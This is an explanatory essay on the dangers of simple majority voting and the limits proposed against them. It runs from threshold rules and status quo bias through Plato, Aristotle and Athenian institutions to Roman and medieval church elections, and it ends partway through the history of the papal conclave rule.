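# The dangers of simple majority voting and the limits proposed against them, from Plato to modern social choice theory

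## What a majority vote is, and four complaints against it

In a majority vote, each member of a group votes, and the option with more than half of the votes wins. Parliaments pass laws this way, and courts with several judges, company boards, clubs and referendums mostly use the same method. The votes are easy to count, every voter has the same weight, and a choice between two options nearly always produces an answer. Critics have objected to majority voting since ancient Athens. They say that voters may not know enough to choose well, that majority decisions can contradict one another, that a majority may mistreat the people it outvotes, and that counting votes ignores how much each person cares. Over the same centuries, people have designed limits on majority voting to meet these objections, and defenders of majority rule have replied that the limits do more harm than majority voting itself.

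### One vote under several rules

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, starts from the idea of an aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines this as a function that assigns one collective decision to each possible combination of individual votes. Suppose a vote in favour counts as +1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention as 0. Majority rule adds up these numbers, and the proposal passes if the total is positive, fails if it is negative and ties if it is zero. A group could use a different function. Three voters who may not abstain can vote in eight combinations, and if each combination can lead to a yes, a no or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules for these three voters alone. They include dictatorship, in which the decision is whatever voter 2 wants, and the perverse rule that the less popular option wins.

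Most real disputes are about a handful of rules that differ in their threshold, or quota, which is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Suppose a body of 100 members votes on a proposal, with 45 for, 40 against and 15 abstaining, so that 85 members cast a vote.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Votes needed out of 85 cast | Result with 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More votes for than against, ignoring abstentions | 43 | Passes |
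| Plurality | More votes than any other option | 43, with only two options | Passes |
| Absolute majority | More than half of all members entitled to vote | 51 | Fails |
| Supermajority of 60% | At least 60% of votes cast | 51 | Fails |
| Supermajority of two thirds | At least two thirds of votes cast | 57 | Fails |
| Unanimity | No votes against | 85 | Fails |

Plurality and simple majority give the same result here only because there are two options. Suppose instead that the 45 members who want a change split between two versions, 25 for one and 20 for the other. Changing nothing then wins under plurality with 40 votes, although 45 of the 85 people who voted wanted some change.

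The same 45 votes are a simple majority but fall six short of an absolute majority. Vermeule (2005) points out in *Absolute Voting Rules* that "a majority" is incomplete, because a rule has to state both a fraction and what it is a fraction of. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes four bases: all seats, all filled seats, the members present, and the members who did not abstain. The choice of base can matter more than the fraction. In one of Vermeule's examples, 40 of 100 members vote yes, 20 vote no, and 40 abstain or stay away. The proposal has two thirds of the votes cast but fails under an absolute majority rule. When the US Senate voted on the Twelfth Amendment, it had 34 members, of whom 22 voted for and 10 against. That was enough for two thirds of the votes cast but one vote short of two thirds of the membership.

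Under an absolute majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose a body of 12 is split six to six and one opponent abstains. The proposal then passes by simple majority, six to five, but under an absolute majority it still fails because it needs seven votes. Scholars disagree about which rule is better. *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) compares the two by calculating probabilities, and Vermeule summarises an earlier version of this work as favouring simple majority on most criteria of welfare. Vermeule defends the absolute rule in some circumstances, partly because it stops a minority from winning a vote while members of the majority are absent.

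### Why a higher threshold favours the status quo

When a proposal falls short of its threshold, the existing arrangements, or status quo, usually stay in force. A simple majority rule gives the status quo at most a slight advantage, since some bodies break ties in its favour, as Miller (2015) notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. The advantage grows quickly as the threshold rises above one half. If a change needs 60% of the votes cast, opponents can block it with anything over 40%, so each opponent offsets one and a half supporters. At two thirds, each opponent offsets two supporters, and under unanimity a single opponent can block the change. In the 100-member body, if the 40 opponents hold firm, supporters would need to win over all 15 abstainers to reach 60%.

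Florida, which requires 60% of the vote to amend its constitution, provided an example in November 2026. *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reported that 59.3% of voters supported raising the cap on the state's emergency reserve from 10% of a year's general revenue to 25%. The cap stayed at 10%. If it had already been 25% and the same people had voted on lowering it to 10%, the 25% cap would have survived easily. The outcome depends on which cap was already in place, even though the voters want the same thing in both cases.

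Social choice theorists say that such a rule lacks neutrality, meaning that it doesn't treat the options equally. Neutrality is one of the conditions in Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on majority rule. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) attribute the bias to the fact that the status quo can win with far less support than its rivals need. They also examine a symmetrical version, in which every option, including the status quo, must reach the same threshold. That removes the bias, but often no option wins, as when the threshold is 60% and the vote is 45 to 40. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options equally, and always produce a winner when one side has more votes.

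People sometimes want a bias towards the status quo. Few object to requiring more than a bare majority of a criminal jury to convict, since most people think a court should presume innocence. A legal presumption in favour of current tax rates is much more open to argument. In a federation, there may be no single status quo to favour, because each member state has its own.

### The four complaints

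The complaint about knowledge applies wherever a question has a right answer that does not depend on the vote. If 70 residents who have never read the engineers' report vote that an old dam is safe, and the 30 who have read it vote that it is not, the result does not make the dam any safer. How much this matters depends on how good the voters' judgement is. If voters judge independently and each is right less than half the time, a larger electorate makes a wrong majority more likely.

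Majority decisions may also be incoherent, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose that a council has three equal factions, which disagree about how to use a vacant site. The first ranks the options park, school, car park; the second ranks them school, car park, park; and the third ranks them car park, park, school. Two thirds of the council then prefer the park to the school, two thirds prefer the school to the car park, and two thirds prefer the car park to the park. This majority cycle leaves the council without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head votes. The result may then depend on the agenda, the order in which the council votes on the options.

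A real case illustrates the complaint about oppression. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution permitted same-sex marriage. That November, opponents amended the constitution to end it, with 52.3% of the vote. Schwartzberg uses this example in *Counting the Many* to show why people who lose rights under majority rule look to higher voting thresholds.

Losing a vote is not in itself oppression. Miller points out that people talk of "the majority" as if it were one group, when different questions usually produce different majorities and today's loser may win tomorrow. The complaint is most serious when there is a persistent minority, a group that loses on most questions because the same people keep forming the majority, as can happen when voters divide by religion or race.

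Intensity is how strongly a voter prefers one outcome to another. Suppose 51 people on a street would mildly like the local bar to stay open until two in the morning, and 49 dread the noise. The bar stays open until two, because a strong objection and a mild preference each count as one vote. This complaint is separate from the one about oppression, because the majority need not be violating anyone's rights and the losers may well win the next vote.

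Schwartzberg divides the objections differently, finding three in common use: that laws become unstable, that a bare majority has no reason to consult the minority, and that vulnerable minorities go unprotected. The complaint about instability overlaps with the one about incoherence, but laws can also swing back and forth because elections change who holds the majority.

### The kinds of limit

Raising the threshold is the remedy most often proposed against oppression. If a measure needs two thirds of the votes, any minority with more than a third can veto it. Supporters have also offered higher thresholds as an answer to the other complaints. On the risk of error, *Counting the Many* credits Rousseau and Condorcet with the argument that a supermajority can be valuable where a mistake would be grave, as in convicting an innocent person. On incoherence, *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018)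 lists two purposes of supermajority requirements: protecting the status quo from accidental majorities, and preventing repeated votes from moving it in a circle.

Thresholds can take some account of intensity if the people who write the rules can guess in advance who will care most. The experimental study *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* starts from the principle that the threshold for a change should be higher when its opponents are expected to feel more strongly. Its subjects chose a voting rule before they knew what they stood to gain or lose. They moved thresholds in the right direction but stayed too close to balanced rules, which left the minority under-protected and substantially reduced welfare.

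Schwartzberg objects that a supermajority threshold gives a veto to any large enough minority, including a powerful one that wants to block the extension of rights to others. She cites the use of the filibuster in the US Senate against civil rights laws. Voters have also rejected higher thresholds. In November 2026 North Dakotans voted down a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments by about 56% to 44%, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026). South Dakotans rejected the same threshold for constitutional initiatives, as Winger (2026) reported in *South Dakota Voters Defeat Ballot Measure That Would have Required 60%*. It would have been hard to meet. Only four of the 13 measures proposed in South Dakota since 2020 had passed, and DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, found that none of the four had got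 above 60%.

A concurrent majority requires a proposal to win a majority within each of several groups. It too is an answer to oppression, and it suits a minority that lives in one region or forms a recognisable community, because a large majority elsewhere cannot override it. In August 2026 Missourians voted on a strict version drafted by the state legislature, under which a citizens' initiative to amend the constitution would have had to win in all eight of the state's congressional districts. ABC News' *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments* (2026) quotes the sponsor, Ed Lewis, who argued that anything with a real consensus behind it could meet that requirement. Critics answered that an initiative could win easily in seven districts and still fail by losing narrowly in the eighth. According to Winger (2026), in *Missouri Voters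 Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*, 19.7% of voters supported the plan.

Constitutional rights put some decisions beyond the reach of an ordinary majority vote, and courts usually enforce them. They protect against oppression more precisely than a supermajority threshold does, because they shield particular interests and leave other business to majority vote. How well they work also depends on how hard the constitution is to change. In 2008, a simple majority of California voters amended the state constitution to take away same-sex couples' right to marry.

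A flag is a formal objection by a stated number of members or users that suspends a decision, forces a review or raises the threshold. It is milder than a veto because the majority may still get its way, later or with more support. The delay gives a minority some protection and gives everyone time to find mistakes. If objecting takes effort, a flag can also roughly indicate how strongly the objectors feel.

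The remaining proposals change the ballot itself. Weighted voting multiplies each person's vote by a number. Shareholders' meetings weight votes by shares owned, and a society worried about ignorance could weight them by competence, though it would no longer be treating voters as equals. Budgeted votes are meant to address the complaint about intensity. Each voter receives the same number of votes or credits to spend across several questions, so spending more on one leaves less for the rest. The residents who dread the noise from the bar could put most of their budget into closing it early, and the 51 who would mildly like a late drink would have to decide whether to match them.

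## Plato's case against deciding by numbers, and the limits Athens set on its assembly

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens decided most public business by simple majority. Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, speak and vote, usually by raising a hand. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Large juries of citizens also decided by majority, and the city filled most offices by drawing lots. Plato (c. 428–348 BC) grew up under this system and saw a jury sentence his teacher Socrates to death in 399 BC. Scholars often call him the first philosophical critic of democracy, though Reid points out in *Plato on Democracy* that Plato also designed a constitution with elections, juries and lotteries.

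### Knowledge against numbers

In Plato's *Laches*, two fathers want to know whether their sons should learn to fight in heavy armour. They consult two generals, who disagree, so one of the fathers asks Socrates for the deciding vote. Socrates objects to settling the matter this way. If they were discussing a boy's athletic training, he asks, wouldn't the opinion of one person who had trained under a good master be worth more than the votes of the other four? The second father agrees, and Socrates supplies the reason: "a good decision is based on knowledge and not on numbers". Set out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, the argument is:

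1. The question has better and worse answers, and knowledge of the subject helps a person find the better ones.
2. One member of a group may have this knowledge while the others lack it.
3. A majority vote gives that member's opinion the same weight as anyone else's.
4. A majority vote can therefore overrule the opinion most likely to be right.
5. The group should follow the member who knows, and if nobody does, it should look for advice elsewhere.

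Socrates adds that people who claim expertise should be able to name their teachers or point to good work they have done. Nobody in the conversation clearly passes this test. The two generals contradict each other, Socrates says he has no knowledge of the matter, and by the end none of them can say what courage is. The argument is useful to a group with one obvious expert, but much less so when the apparent experts disagree, as they often do in politics.

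Plato's argument applies to government only if ruling is a skill like medicine or navigation. Reid explains that a skill, *technē* in Greek, was a full-time trade that took aptitude, long training and an understanding of causes. The Athenians elected their generals because they thought command required expertise, but they filled most civilian posts by lot. Plato thought governing required expertise too. In one of his dialogues, the sophist Protagoras presents the opposing view, suggesting that everyone has political skill, much as everyone can speak their native language. In another, Plato doubts that a city of a thousand people would contain even fifty expert checkers players, let alone experts in government.

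Reid observes that this argument counts against oligarchy almost as much as against democracy. Greek oligarchies usually gave power to between 10% and 20% of the population. If 50 people in a city of 1,000 had political skill, and skill were unrelated to wealth, an oligarchy of 150 would include seven or eight of them. The other 142 or so members could easily outvote them.

### Whether voters can recognise an expert

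Plato's case against elections depends on the claim that most people cannot recognise who has political knowledge, and not only on the claim that they lack it themselves. Someone who does not know how to set a broken leg can still choose a doctor by asking how earlier patients got on. If voters could choose politicians in the same way, their ignorance would be a reason to elect knowledgeable people and leave the details to them, rather than a reason to stop holding votes.

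Plato makes this case in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates says that if a doctor and a cook competed before children, or adults as foolish as children, over which of them understood healthy food, the doctor would starve to death. Socrates later predicts that if anyone took him to court, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter medicines, whereas the cook gave them plenty of nice things. If the doctor replied truthfully that he did it all for their health, the jury would shout him down.

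1. What people find pleasant is sometimes bad for them.
2. A speaker who needs votes does best by offering what voters find pleasant.
3. Voters who lack knowledge of a subject judge the speakers by how pleasant their proposals are.
4. When a pleasant proposal competes with a beneficial one, the pleasant one therefore tends to win, even if an expert is there to oppose it.

Callicles, the politician arguing with Socrates, rejects the first premise. He holds that the pleasant and the good are the same, so a politician who gives people what they want is doing the job properly.

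Book VI of Plato's *Republic* compares the people to a ship's owner and politicians to his sailors. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is slightly deaf, has poor eyesight and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation, and they threaten to kill anyone who says it can be taught. They pester the owner, drug him or get him drunk, and kill or throw overboard any rivals who win his favour. They praise whoever is best at getting control of the helm as a master navigator, and they call the true pilot, who studies the winds and stars, a useless stargazer. Because the owner keeps hearing that navigation can't be taught, he has no reason to look for a trained navigator.

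A little later, Plato compares paid teachers of rhetoric to the keeper of a large, strong animal. The keeper learns which sounds calm or enrage it, and he calls whatever pleases it good and whatever annoys it bad, without knowing whether any of its desires really are good. Plato thinks the roar of applause or anger in an assembly shapes a young man's opinions more than any private tutor can. As a result, Reid explains, speakers who sincerely share their audience's values sound more convincing than those who are pretending, so they have an advantage in winning votes, and voters hear their own beliefs repeated back with greater skill. Errors that arise this way all lean in the same direction, so adding more voters would not cancel them out.

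### Two kinds of equality

Plato also objected to equal political shares regardless of whether they led to good decisions. Book VIII of the *Republic* describes democracy as a charming, disorderly system that fills most offices by lot and gives "a kind of equality indiscriminately to equals and unequals alike". In the *Laws*, a late work, Plato distinguishes two kinds of equality. One gives everybody the same amount, and any city can achieve it by drawing lots. The other gives more to people of greater virtue and education. Plato calls the second kind the judgement of Zeus and admits that human beings seldom manage it.

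Suppose three citizens have merits of 3, 1 and 1. If each has one vote, the two lesser citizens win by two to one. If votes are proportional to merit, the first citizen wins by three to two. Plato was writing about honours and offices, but the argument extends to votes:

1. Justice gives people shares in proportion to their merit.
2. Virtue and education are the relevant merits for a share in government, and citizens differ in both.
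3. Equal votes, and lotteries open to everyone, give all citizens the same share.
4. They are therefore unjust to the better citizens.
5. Abolishing them would cause so much discontent that a city has to use both kinds of equality, while relying on the lot as little as possible.

The constitution in the *Laws* is a compromise along these lines. Its council has 360 members, 90 from each of four property classes. The citizens elect 180 candidates from each class, and a lottery then removes half. Fines for failing to vote fall mainly on the richer classes, which would tend to raise their turnout. Reid notes that the poorest citizen could still hold the highest offices, because Plato saw no connection between wealth and the ability to govern. The assembly, however, has little to debate. A small group of experienced magistrates, the Guardians of the Law, makes the laws, and the courts ban rhetoric.

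### Two votes the Athenians regretted

Critics of Athenian democracy often cite two decisions from the Peloponnesian War, which Athens fought against Sparta from 431 to 404 BC. The first concerned Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos that had revolted against Athenian control. After it surrendered in 427 BC, Cleon, the most influential popular speaker of the day, proposed killing all its adult men and enslaving the women and children. The assembly voted in favor and sent a warship with the order. According to Thucydides's *History*, most citizens soon wanted a chance to reconsider, and the authorities called another meeting.

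Cleon urged the assembly to stand by its decision. In the version of the debate *Prospect* quotes, he said that ordinary people generally govern states better than intellectuals. His opponent Diodotus replied that haste and anger were the greatest obstacles to a good decision. Thucydides writes that the show of hands was almost equal, but Diodotus won. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first, with a crew who ate while they rowed and slept in turns. It arrived when the Athenian commander had read the first order and was preparing to carry it out. On another motion of Cleon's, the Athenians still executed more than a thousand men as leaders of the revolt.

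In the first vote, a majority acted in anger, but another majority vote corrected the decision a day later. By then the massacre was the status quo, and the second vote was almost equal, so a two-thirds requirement for changing the decision would have left the order in force. A two-thirds rule might also have stopped the original decree, but Thucydides gives no count for that vote.

The second case, which ended worse, began in 406 BC, when an Athenian fleet under eight generals defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands but failed to pick up survivors from its own wrecked ships. The generals blamed a storm. Six of them returned to Athens, where the assembly allowed them only short speeches. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that they were close to persuading the assembly when it grew too dark to count hands. The assembly adjourned and asked the Council, which prepared the assembly's business,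 to propose how the generals should be tried.

The Council came back with a motion, drafted by Callixeinus, to hold a single vote on all eight generals together without a further hearing, with death as the penalty. Euryptolemus, a relative of one of the generals, began to prosecute Callixeinus for making an unlawful proposal. Most of the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. When another speaker moved to judge the objectors by the same vote as the generals, they dropped the prosecution. Some members of the presiding committee refused to put the motion to the vote, but the crowd threatened them too, and all of them gave way except Socrates.

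Euryptolemus next moved that each general should have a separate trial. He pointed out that one of the eight had been on a disabled ship and needed rescuing, yet would be judged together with the rest. According to Xenophon, the assembly voted for separate trials, but after a sworn objection it voted again and chose the single verdict. It condemned all eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. Not long afterwards the Athenians repented and voted to bring charges against the people who had deceived them, including Callixeinus. He escaped before his trial, and when he later returned he starved to death, hated by everyone.

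Xenophon disliked the democracy and may have made the crowd look worse than it was, but the later vote against Callixeinus suggests that many Athenians came to share Xenophon's view of the trial. By then the generals had been executed, so the assembly could not undo its decision as it had when it withdrew the order sent to Mytilene.

### How Athens restrained its assembly

Athens already had rules that should have stopped the trial. Under one of them, the assembly could vote only on business that the Council had considered first. The Council was a body of 500 citizens, 50 from each of the ten tribes, chosen by lot for a year. Its draft could recommend a decision or leave the question open, and speakers in the assembly could propose changes. The rule made it hard to rush through a surprise motion, but it gave no protection in 406 BC, when the unlawful motion came from the Council itself.

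Ostracism, a vote to exile one person from Athens for ten years, required 6,000 votes. Each year the assembly decided whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, the citizens met some weeks later, and each handed in a piece of pottery with a name scratched on it. The man named most often had to leave, though he kept his property and citizenship. Ancient writers disagree about which votes counted toward the 6,000. Plutarch treats it as the minimum number of votes cast in total, and most historians follow him, but Philochorus applies it to the votes against one man. If 6,500 people voted and 2,600 of them named the same man, he would be exiled on 40% of the vote by Plutarch's account, but nobody would be exiled by Philochorus's. If Plutarch is right, the rule prevented a thinly attended meeting from exiling anyone, but a man could still be exiled when most voters had not named him.

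The strongest check was the *graphē paranomōn*, a prosecution for making an unlawful proposal, which Euryptolemus tried to use. Any citizen could swear that he would prosecute the author of a proposal, either before or after the assembly had voted on it. The oath suspended the proposal until a jury, normally of at least 500 citizens, had heard both sides. If most of the jurors found against the author, the proposal lapsed and he paid a fine, which could be ruinous. A third conviction cost him the right to make proposals. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jury's votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas. This was an early example of a rule that lets a single objector suspend a majority decision, with a penalty to discourage frivolous use. It failed in 406 BC because the majority it was supposed to restrain could frighten the objectors into dropping the prosecution.

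After civil war and the restoration of democracy in 403 BC, the Athenians took the final decision on permanent laws away from the assembly. It continued to pass decrees on particular matters such as war and finance, but a decree could not override a law. The assembly could start the process of changing a law, but a separate board heard the arguments for the new and old versions and decided by majority. On the usual account, the board's members came from the citizens who had sworn the jurors' oath that year, although historians disagree about how the city selected them.

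These checks added delay, a second hearing and personal risk for the people who made proposals. None required a supermajority or gave a minority a veto. They could help prevent haste like that at Mytilene and, if people respected them, illegality like that of the Arginusae trial. They did not address Plato's complaint that voters lacked knowledge, since the jurors and lawmakers were ordinary citizens too.

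### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle (384–322 BC), who studied with Plato for about twenty years, answered that complaint in Book III, chapter 11 of his *Politics*. He argues that many individually unremarkable people may judge better together than a few excellent people, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner one person pays for. He says a crowd is a good judge of music and poetry for the same reason, since different people appreciate different parts of a work and together they appreciate the whole.

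Suppose a city is considering a plan for a new harbour. A fisherman knows the currents, a mason knows the stone, a merchant knows how many ships will come and a treasurer knows what the city can afford. Together they may understand more of the plan than one engineer who knows only about currents and stone. But counting their votes does not combine what they know. If only the fisherman sees that the harbour will silt up, and the others find no fault in the parts they understand, the plan passes by three to one unless he can persuade them before the vote. Aristotle's argument therefore supports discussion followed by a vote better than it supports a vote alone. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, supports deciding by large numbers even without discussion.

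Aristotle did not think this held for every crowd, and said that some groups were hardly better than animals. He would let ordinary citizens elect officials and examine their conduct afterwards, but he was wary of letting them hold the highest offices as individuals. He also warned that a city that excludes its many poor from all honours will be full of enemies.

Aristotle answered the claim about recognition separately, arguing that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, a pilot can judge a rudder better than a carpenter, and a guest can judge a feast better than the cook. Citizens likewise live under the laws and can tell whether they work. This argument is persuasive where people feel the effects soon and can see what caused them. It is weaker in cases like that of Plato's cook, whose customers enjoy their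 meals now and fall ill later.

### Counting people and property

In Book VI, chapter 3 of the *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that democrats thought it just for the majority of people to decide, and oligarchs for those who owned the greater share of property. He found both principles dangerous, because the majority could confiscate the property of the rich, and a man who owned more than all the other rich people combined could claim to rule alone.

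Under Aristotle's compromise, a decision stands if a majority of the rich and a majority of the poor both support it. If the two classes disagree, the city adds up the property of everyone on each side, and the side with more property wins. In his example, six of the ten rich citizens and five of the twenty poor ones support a measure, while the other four rich and fifteen poor oppose it, so property decides. Aristotle gives no figures for property, but we can assume that each poor citizen owns one unit and all the rich own equal amounts.

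| Units owned by each rich citizen | Supporters (6 rich, 5 poor) | Opponents (4 rich, 15 poor) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as counting heads | 11 | 19 | Fails |
| 2 | 17 | 23 | Fails |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | Tie, settled by lot |
| 10 | 65 | 55 | Passes |

If each rich citizen owns *w* units, the measure passes when 6*w* + 5 is greater than 4*w* + 15, or when *w* is greater than 5. The side with most of the rich therefore wins only if the gap in wealth is wide enough to outweigh the other side's larger numbers.

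When everyone within a class owns the same amount, the first stage makes no difference, because any measure that wins a majority of both classes also wins on property. The first stage matters when one person is far richer than the rest. Suppose one man owns 100 units, the other nine rich citizens own 5 each and the twenty poor own 1 each. If property alone counted, he would outvote everyone else by 100 to 65. Under Aristotle's rule he loses, because majorities of both classes oppose him. But if he wins over five other rich citizens, the classes disagree, so property decides and his side wins by 125 to 40.

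Aristotle's rule is meant to pick a winner in every dispute, so a disagreement between the classes does not automatically preserve the status quo. Calhoun's concurrent majority, a nineteenth-century proposal, would instead let either group block a measure. Aristotle's rule protects the rich from confiscation but greatly disadvantages the poor. If each rich citizen owns ten units, the rich hold 100 of the 120 units and win every dispute in which they are united, so the poor could be persistently outvoted despite their greater numbers. Nor does the rule help with the problem of knowledge, unless owning property makes people better judges.

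### Which of Plato's premises are in dispute

One objection to the comparison with navigation is that a ship's owner normally decides where the ship is going, and the pilot's skill lies in getting there. Many political disagreements are about what the goals should be. Plato would not accept this division. As Reid explains, Plato's ideal statesman knows whether a war is worth fighting as well as when to fight it, and his philosopher-rulers train until the age of fifty to understand what goodness is. The argument is much weaker for anyone who doubts that such knowledge exists or that training can provide it.

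Plato's claim that most people know little about politics has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites considerable evidence that citizens of large democracies are ill-informed and apathetic. It also cites research showing that they often reason in ways that protect their political identities, which gives some support to the claim that they cannot recognise good leaders. The philosopher John Dewey argued, however, that experts need the public to tell them where the problems are, much as Aristotle thought that the occupant should judge the house.

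Even if some people know more, it may not be safe to give them more power. The demographic objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is that any test of expertise is likely to select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases could outweigh their knowledge. This applies to modern proposals for rule by the knowledgeable as well as to Plato's. By the time he wrote the *Laws*, Plato himself doubted that any person could be as incorruptible as his ideal rulers had to be, and he put his trust in laws instead.

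The premise that justice follows merit has had fierce critics. Barrow, in *Equality*, quotes Karl Popper's charge that Plato was out to destroy the principle of equality, and Bertrand Russell's observation that Plato's definition of justice permits inequalities of power and privilege. Saxonhouse (1998), in *Democracy, Equality, and Eide*, reads Book VIII of the *Republic* as exploring what happens in a society so committed to freedom and equality that it lacks fixed forms or categories, which she finds more interesting than simple contempt for the masses. Proportional equality also requires a way to measure virtue, which Plato conceded is hard to find.

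The record of modern democracies is hard to reconcile with Plato's prediction that voters will reliably choose the cook over the doctor. The economist Amartya Sen found that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and other researchers have linked democracy to economic growth and stronger protection of basic rights. But modern democracies mostly elect representatives and also rely on courts and officials, so their success is weaker evidence about an assembly like Athens's, which could decide a general's guilt in an afternoon.

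## Two-thirds votes and pairwise counts from Rome to the seventeenth century

Roman courts, like Athenian ones, convicted by majority, but they set a higher threshold for deciding whether a case was ready for a verdict. Under a law of about 123 BC on extortion by officials, the court heard a case again if more than a third of the fifty jurors said it was not clear enough to decide. Once two thirds were ready to vote, a simple majority could convict, and a tie meant acquittal.

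The Roman Senate also decided by majority, and one of Pliny the Younger's *Letters* contains an early discussion of how to take such a vote when there are three options. In AD 105 the consul Afranius Dexter died violently. The senators did not know whether he had killed himself, been murdered by his household, or been killed by them on his own orders. They had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny proposed acquittal, a second senator proposed banishment and a third proposed death.

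The supporters of death and banishment sat together, intending to defeat acquittal first and settle the punishment afterwards. Pliny, who had proposed acquittal, objected that they agreed only in disliking his proposal. He argued that if three judges favoured death, banishment and acquittal respectively, the first two should not combine against the third, because nobody can be both executed and banished. He wanted the Senate to count the three groups separately, so that the largest would win.

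Pliny gives no figures, but Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, suggests 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death. Suppose also that banishment was the second choice of everyone who wanted acquittal or death.

| Procedure | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to punish, then how | Punish 55, acquit 45 | Banish 70, execute 30 | Banishment |
| Count three groups separately, as Pliny asked | Acquit 45, execute 30, banish 25 | None | Acquittal |
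| Withdraw the death proposal, then vote | Banish 55, acquit 45 | None | Banishment |

The senators have the same preferences in every row, so the results differ only because the presiding officer puts the question differently. Banishment is the Condorcet winner, since it beats acquittal by 55 to 45 and death by 70 to 30, but it comes last in a three-way count because it has the fewest first choices.

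Pliny won the argument about procedure, but it did him little good. The senator who had proposed death, apparently fearing an acquittal, withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, along with his followers. Pliny never says which side won, though Whitton thinks it was clearly banishment. In the translation in Roman Letters' *To Ariston*, the supporters of acquittal outnumber the other two groups combined, but if so, the senator's switch could not have prevented an acquittal.

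In another letter, also on Roman Letters, Pliny complained that the Senate counted votes without weighing them, which gave equal power to people of very unequal judgement. He conceded that a public council could not do anything else. Medieval churchmen spent several centuries trying to weigh votes.

### The greater and sounder part

Christians believed that a Church election should reveal God's choice, and they took unanimity as the sign of it. In 420 the emperor Honorius ruled that if rival factions elected two popes, neither would hold office and a new election would have to be unanimous, which gave every elector a veto. *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, by McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, reports that the rule led to frequent deadlocks and schisms.

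The Rule of St Benedict, which a sixth-century abbot wrote for his monks, let the whole community choose an abbot unanimously, or a part of it, "no matter how small", choose him if that part had sounder judgement. Church lawyers later combined judgement with numbers in the formula *maior et sanior pars*, the greater and sounder part. A voter's soundness might depend on rank, seniority, merit or zeal, and some lawyers also considered the candidate's merits.

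The formula worked only when the larger group was also the sounder one. Suppose seven of a cathedral's twelve canons vote for one candidate, while the dean and the four oldest canons vote for another. The five can claim to be the sounder part even though they are outnumbered. Christin (2012) points out in *The Slow Triumph of the Majority* that lawyers never agreed on what made a group sound, so the losers always had grounds for a challenge. A bishop, an archbishop or the pope then had to decide.

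In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops in Rome, tried to restrict these challenges, complaining that a few people were blocking elections out of wilfulness. Its sixteenth canon, translated in Arcane Knowledge's *Third Lateran Council (1179)*, required churches to carry out the choice of the greater and sounder part unless the smaller party showed a reasonable objection.

Arguments about soundness continued long afterwards. In the 1740s two men at the University of Paris disputed an election. One appealed to the number of votes, the other to his 34 years of membership against his rival's four. Christin reports that by 1771 a leading canon lawyer was describing judgements of soundness as a source of lawsuits.

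### Two thirds in place of unanimity

A disputed papal election could not be settled by appeal to a superior, since the pope had none. A decree of 1059 had excluded laymen from the election but, according to History News Network, made no provision for a split among the cardinals. In 1159 they elected two popes, Alexander III and Victor IV. IntraText's *III Lateran Council* records that Victor had the support of fewer cardinals but was backed by the emperor, Frederick I. Alexander and Frederick made peace only in 1177.

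Two years later, Alexander's council adopted the two-thirds rule. Full agreement is still the normal outcome in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*. If the cardinals cannot reach it, the man chosen by two thirds of them becomes pope, even if the other third refuses to accept him. Anyone who claims the office with less support faces excommunication. Other churches were to keep following the decision of the greater and sounder part, because a higher authority could resolve their doubts.

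Schwartzberg uses this history to argue that people first adopted supermajority rules to cope with persistent disagreement when decisions had to be unanimous. Cardinals could be mistaken or stubborn, and a threshold below 100% allowed for that while still giving weight to each one's judgement. It also reduced the pressure on the last few dissenters to give in. In her account, supermajorities became mainly a remedy for the faults of majority rule only in the past two centuries or so, and she thinks they are poorly suited to that purpose.

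Other evidence from the period supports her. The Gilbertines, an English order of monks and nuns founded in the twelfth century, expected to decide unanimously but accepted a majority of three to one when they could not. Some abbeys had used two thirds before the papacy did. The cardinals had not been electing popes by simple majority, so the reform of 1179 lowered the threshold they were supposed to meet. Alexander could have chosen a simple majority, though, and under his rule a candidate with 60% of the votes still fell short.

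The rule also made an election hard to undo, as McLean and colleagues explain. Suppose that 24 cardinals elect a pope by 16 to 8. To elect a rival, the eight losers would have to win over eight of the pope's 16 supporters. Under simple majority, if a pope were elected by 13 to 11, a rival would need to win over only two. Alexander had introduced the two-thirds threshold to stop schisms, but by 1458 Pius II could describe his own election by two thirds of the cardinals as the work of the Holy Ghost.

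### How the conclave rule changed

A two-thirds majority was hard to reach. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals left the papacy vacant for 34 months. The local people besieged them in the bishop's palace, took off its roof and allowed in only bread and water. The cardinals finally handed the choice to a small committee, which elected Gregory X. In 1274 he made confinement compulsory. The cardinals had to live together in a locked room, or conclave, with less food from the fourth day and only bread, water and wine after the ninth. They also received no income until they elected someone.

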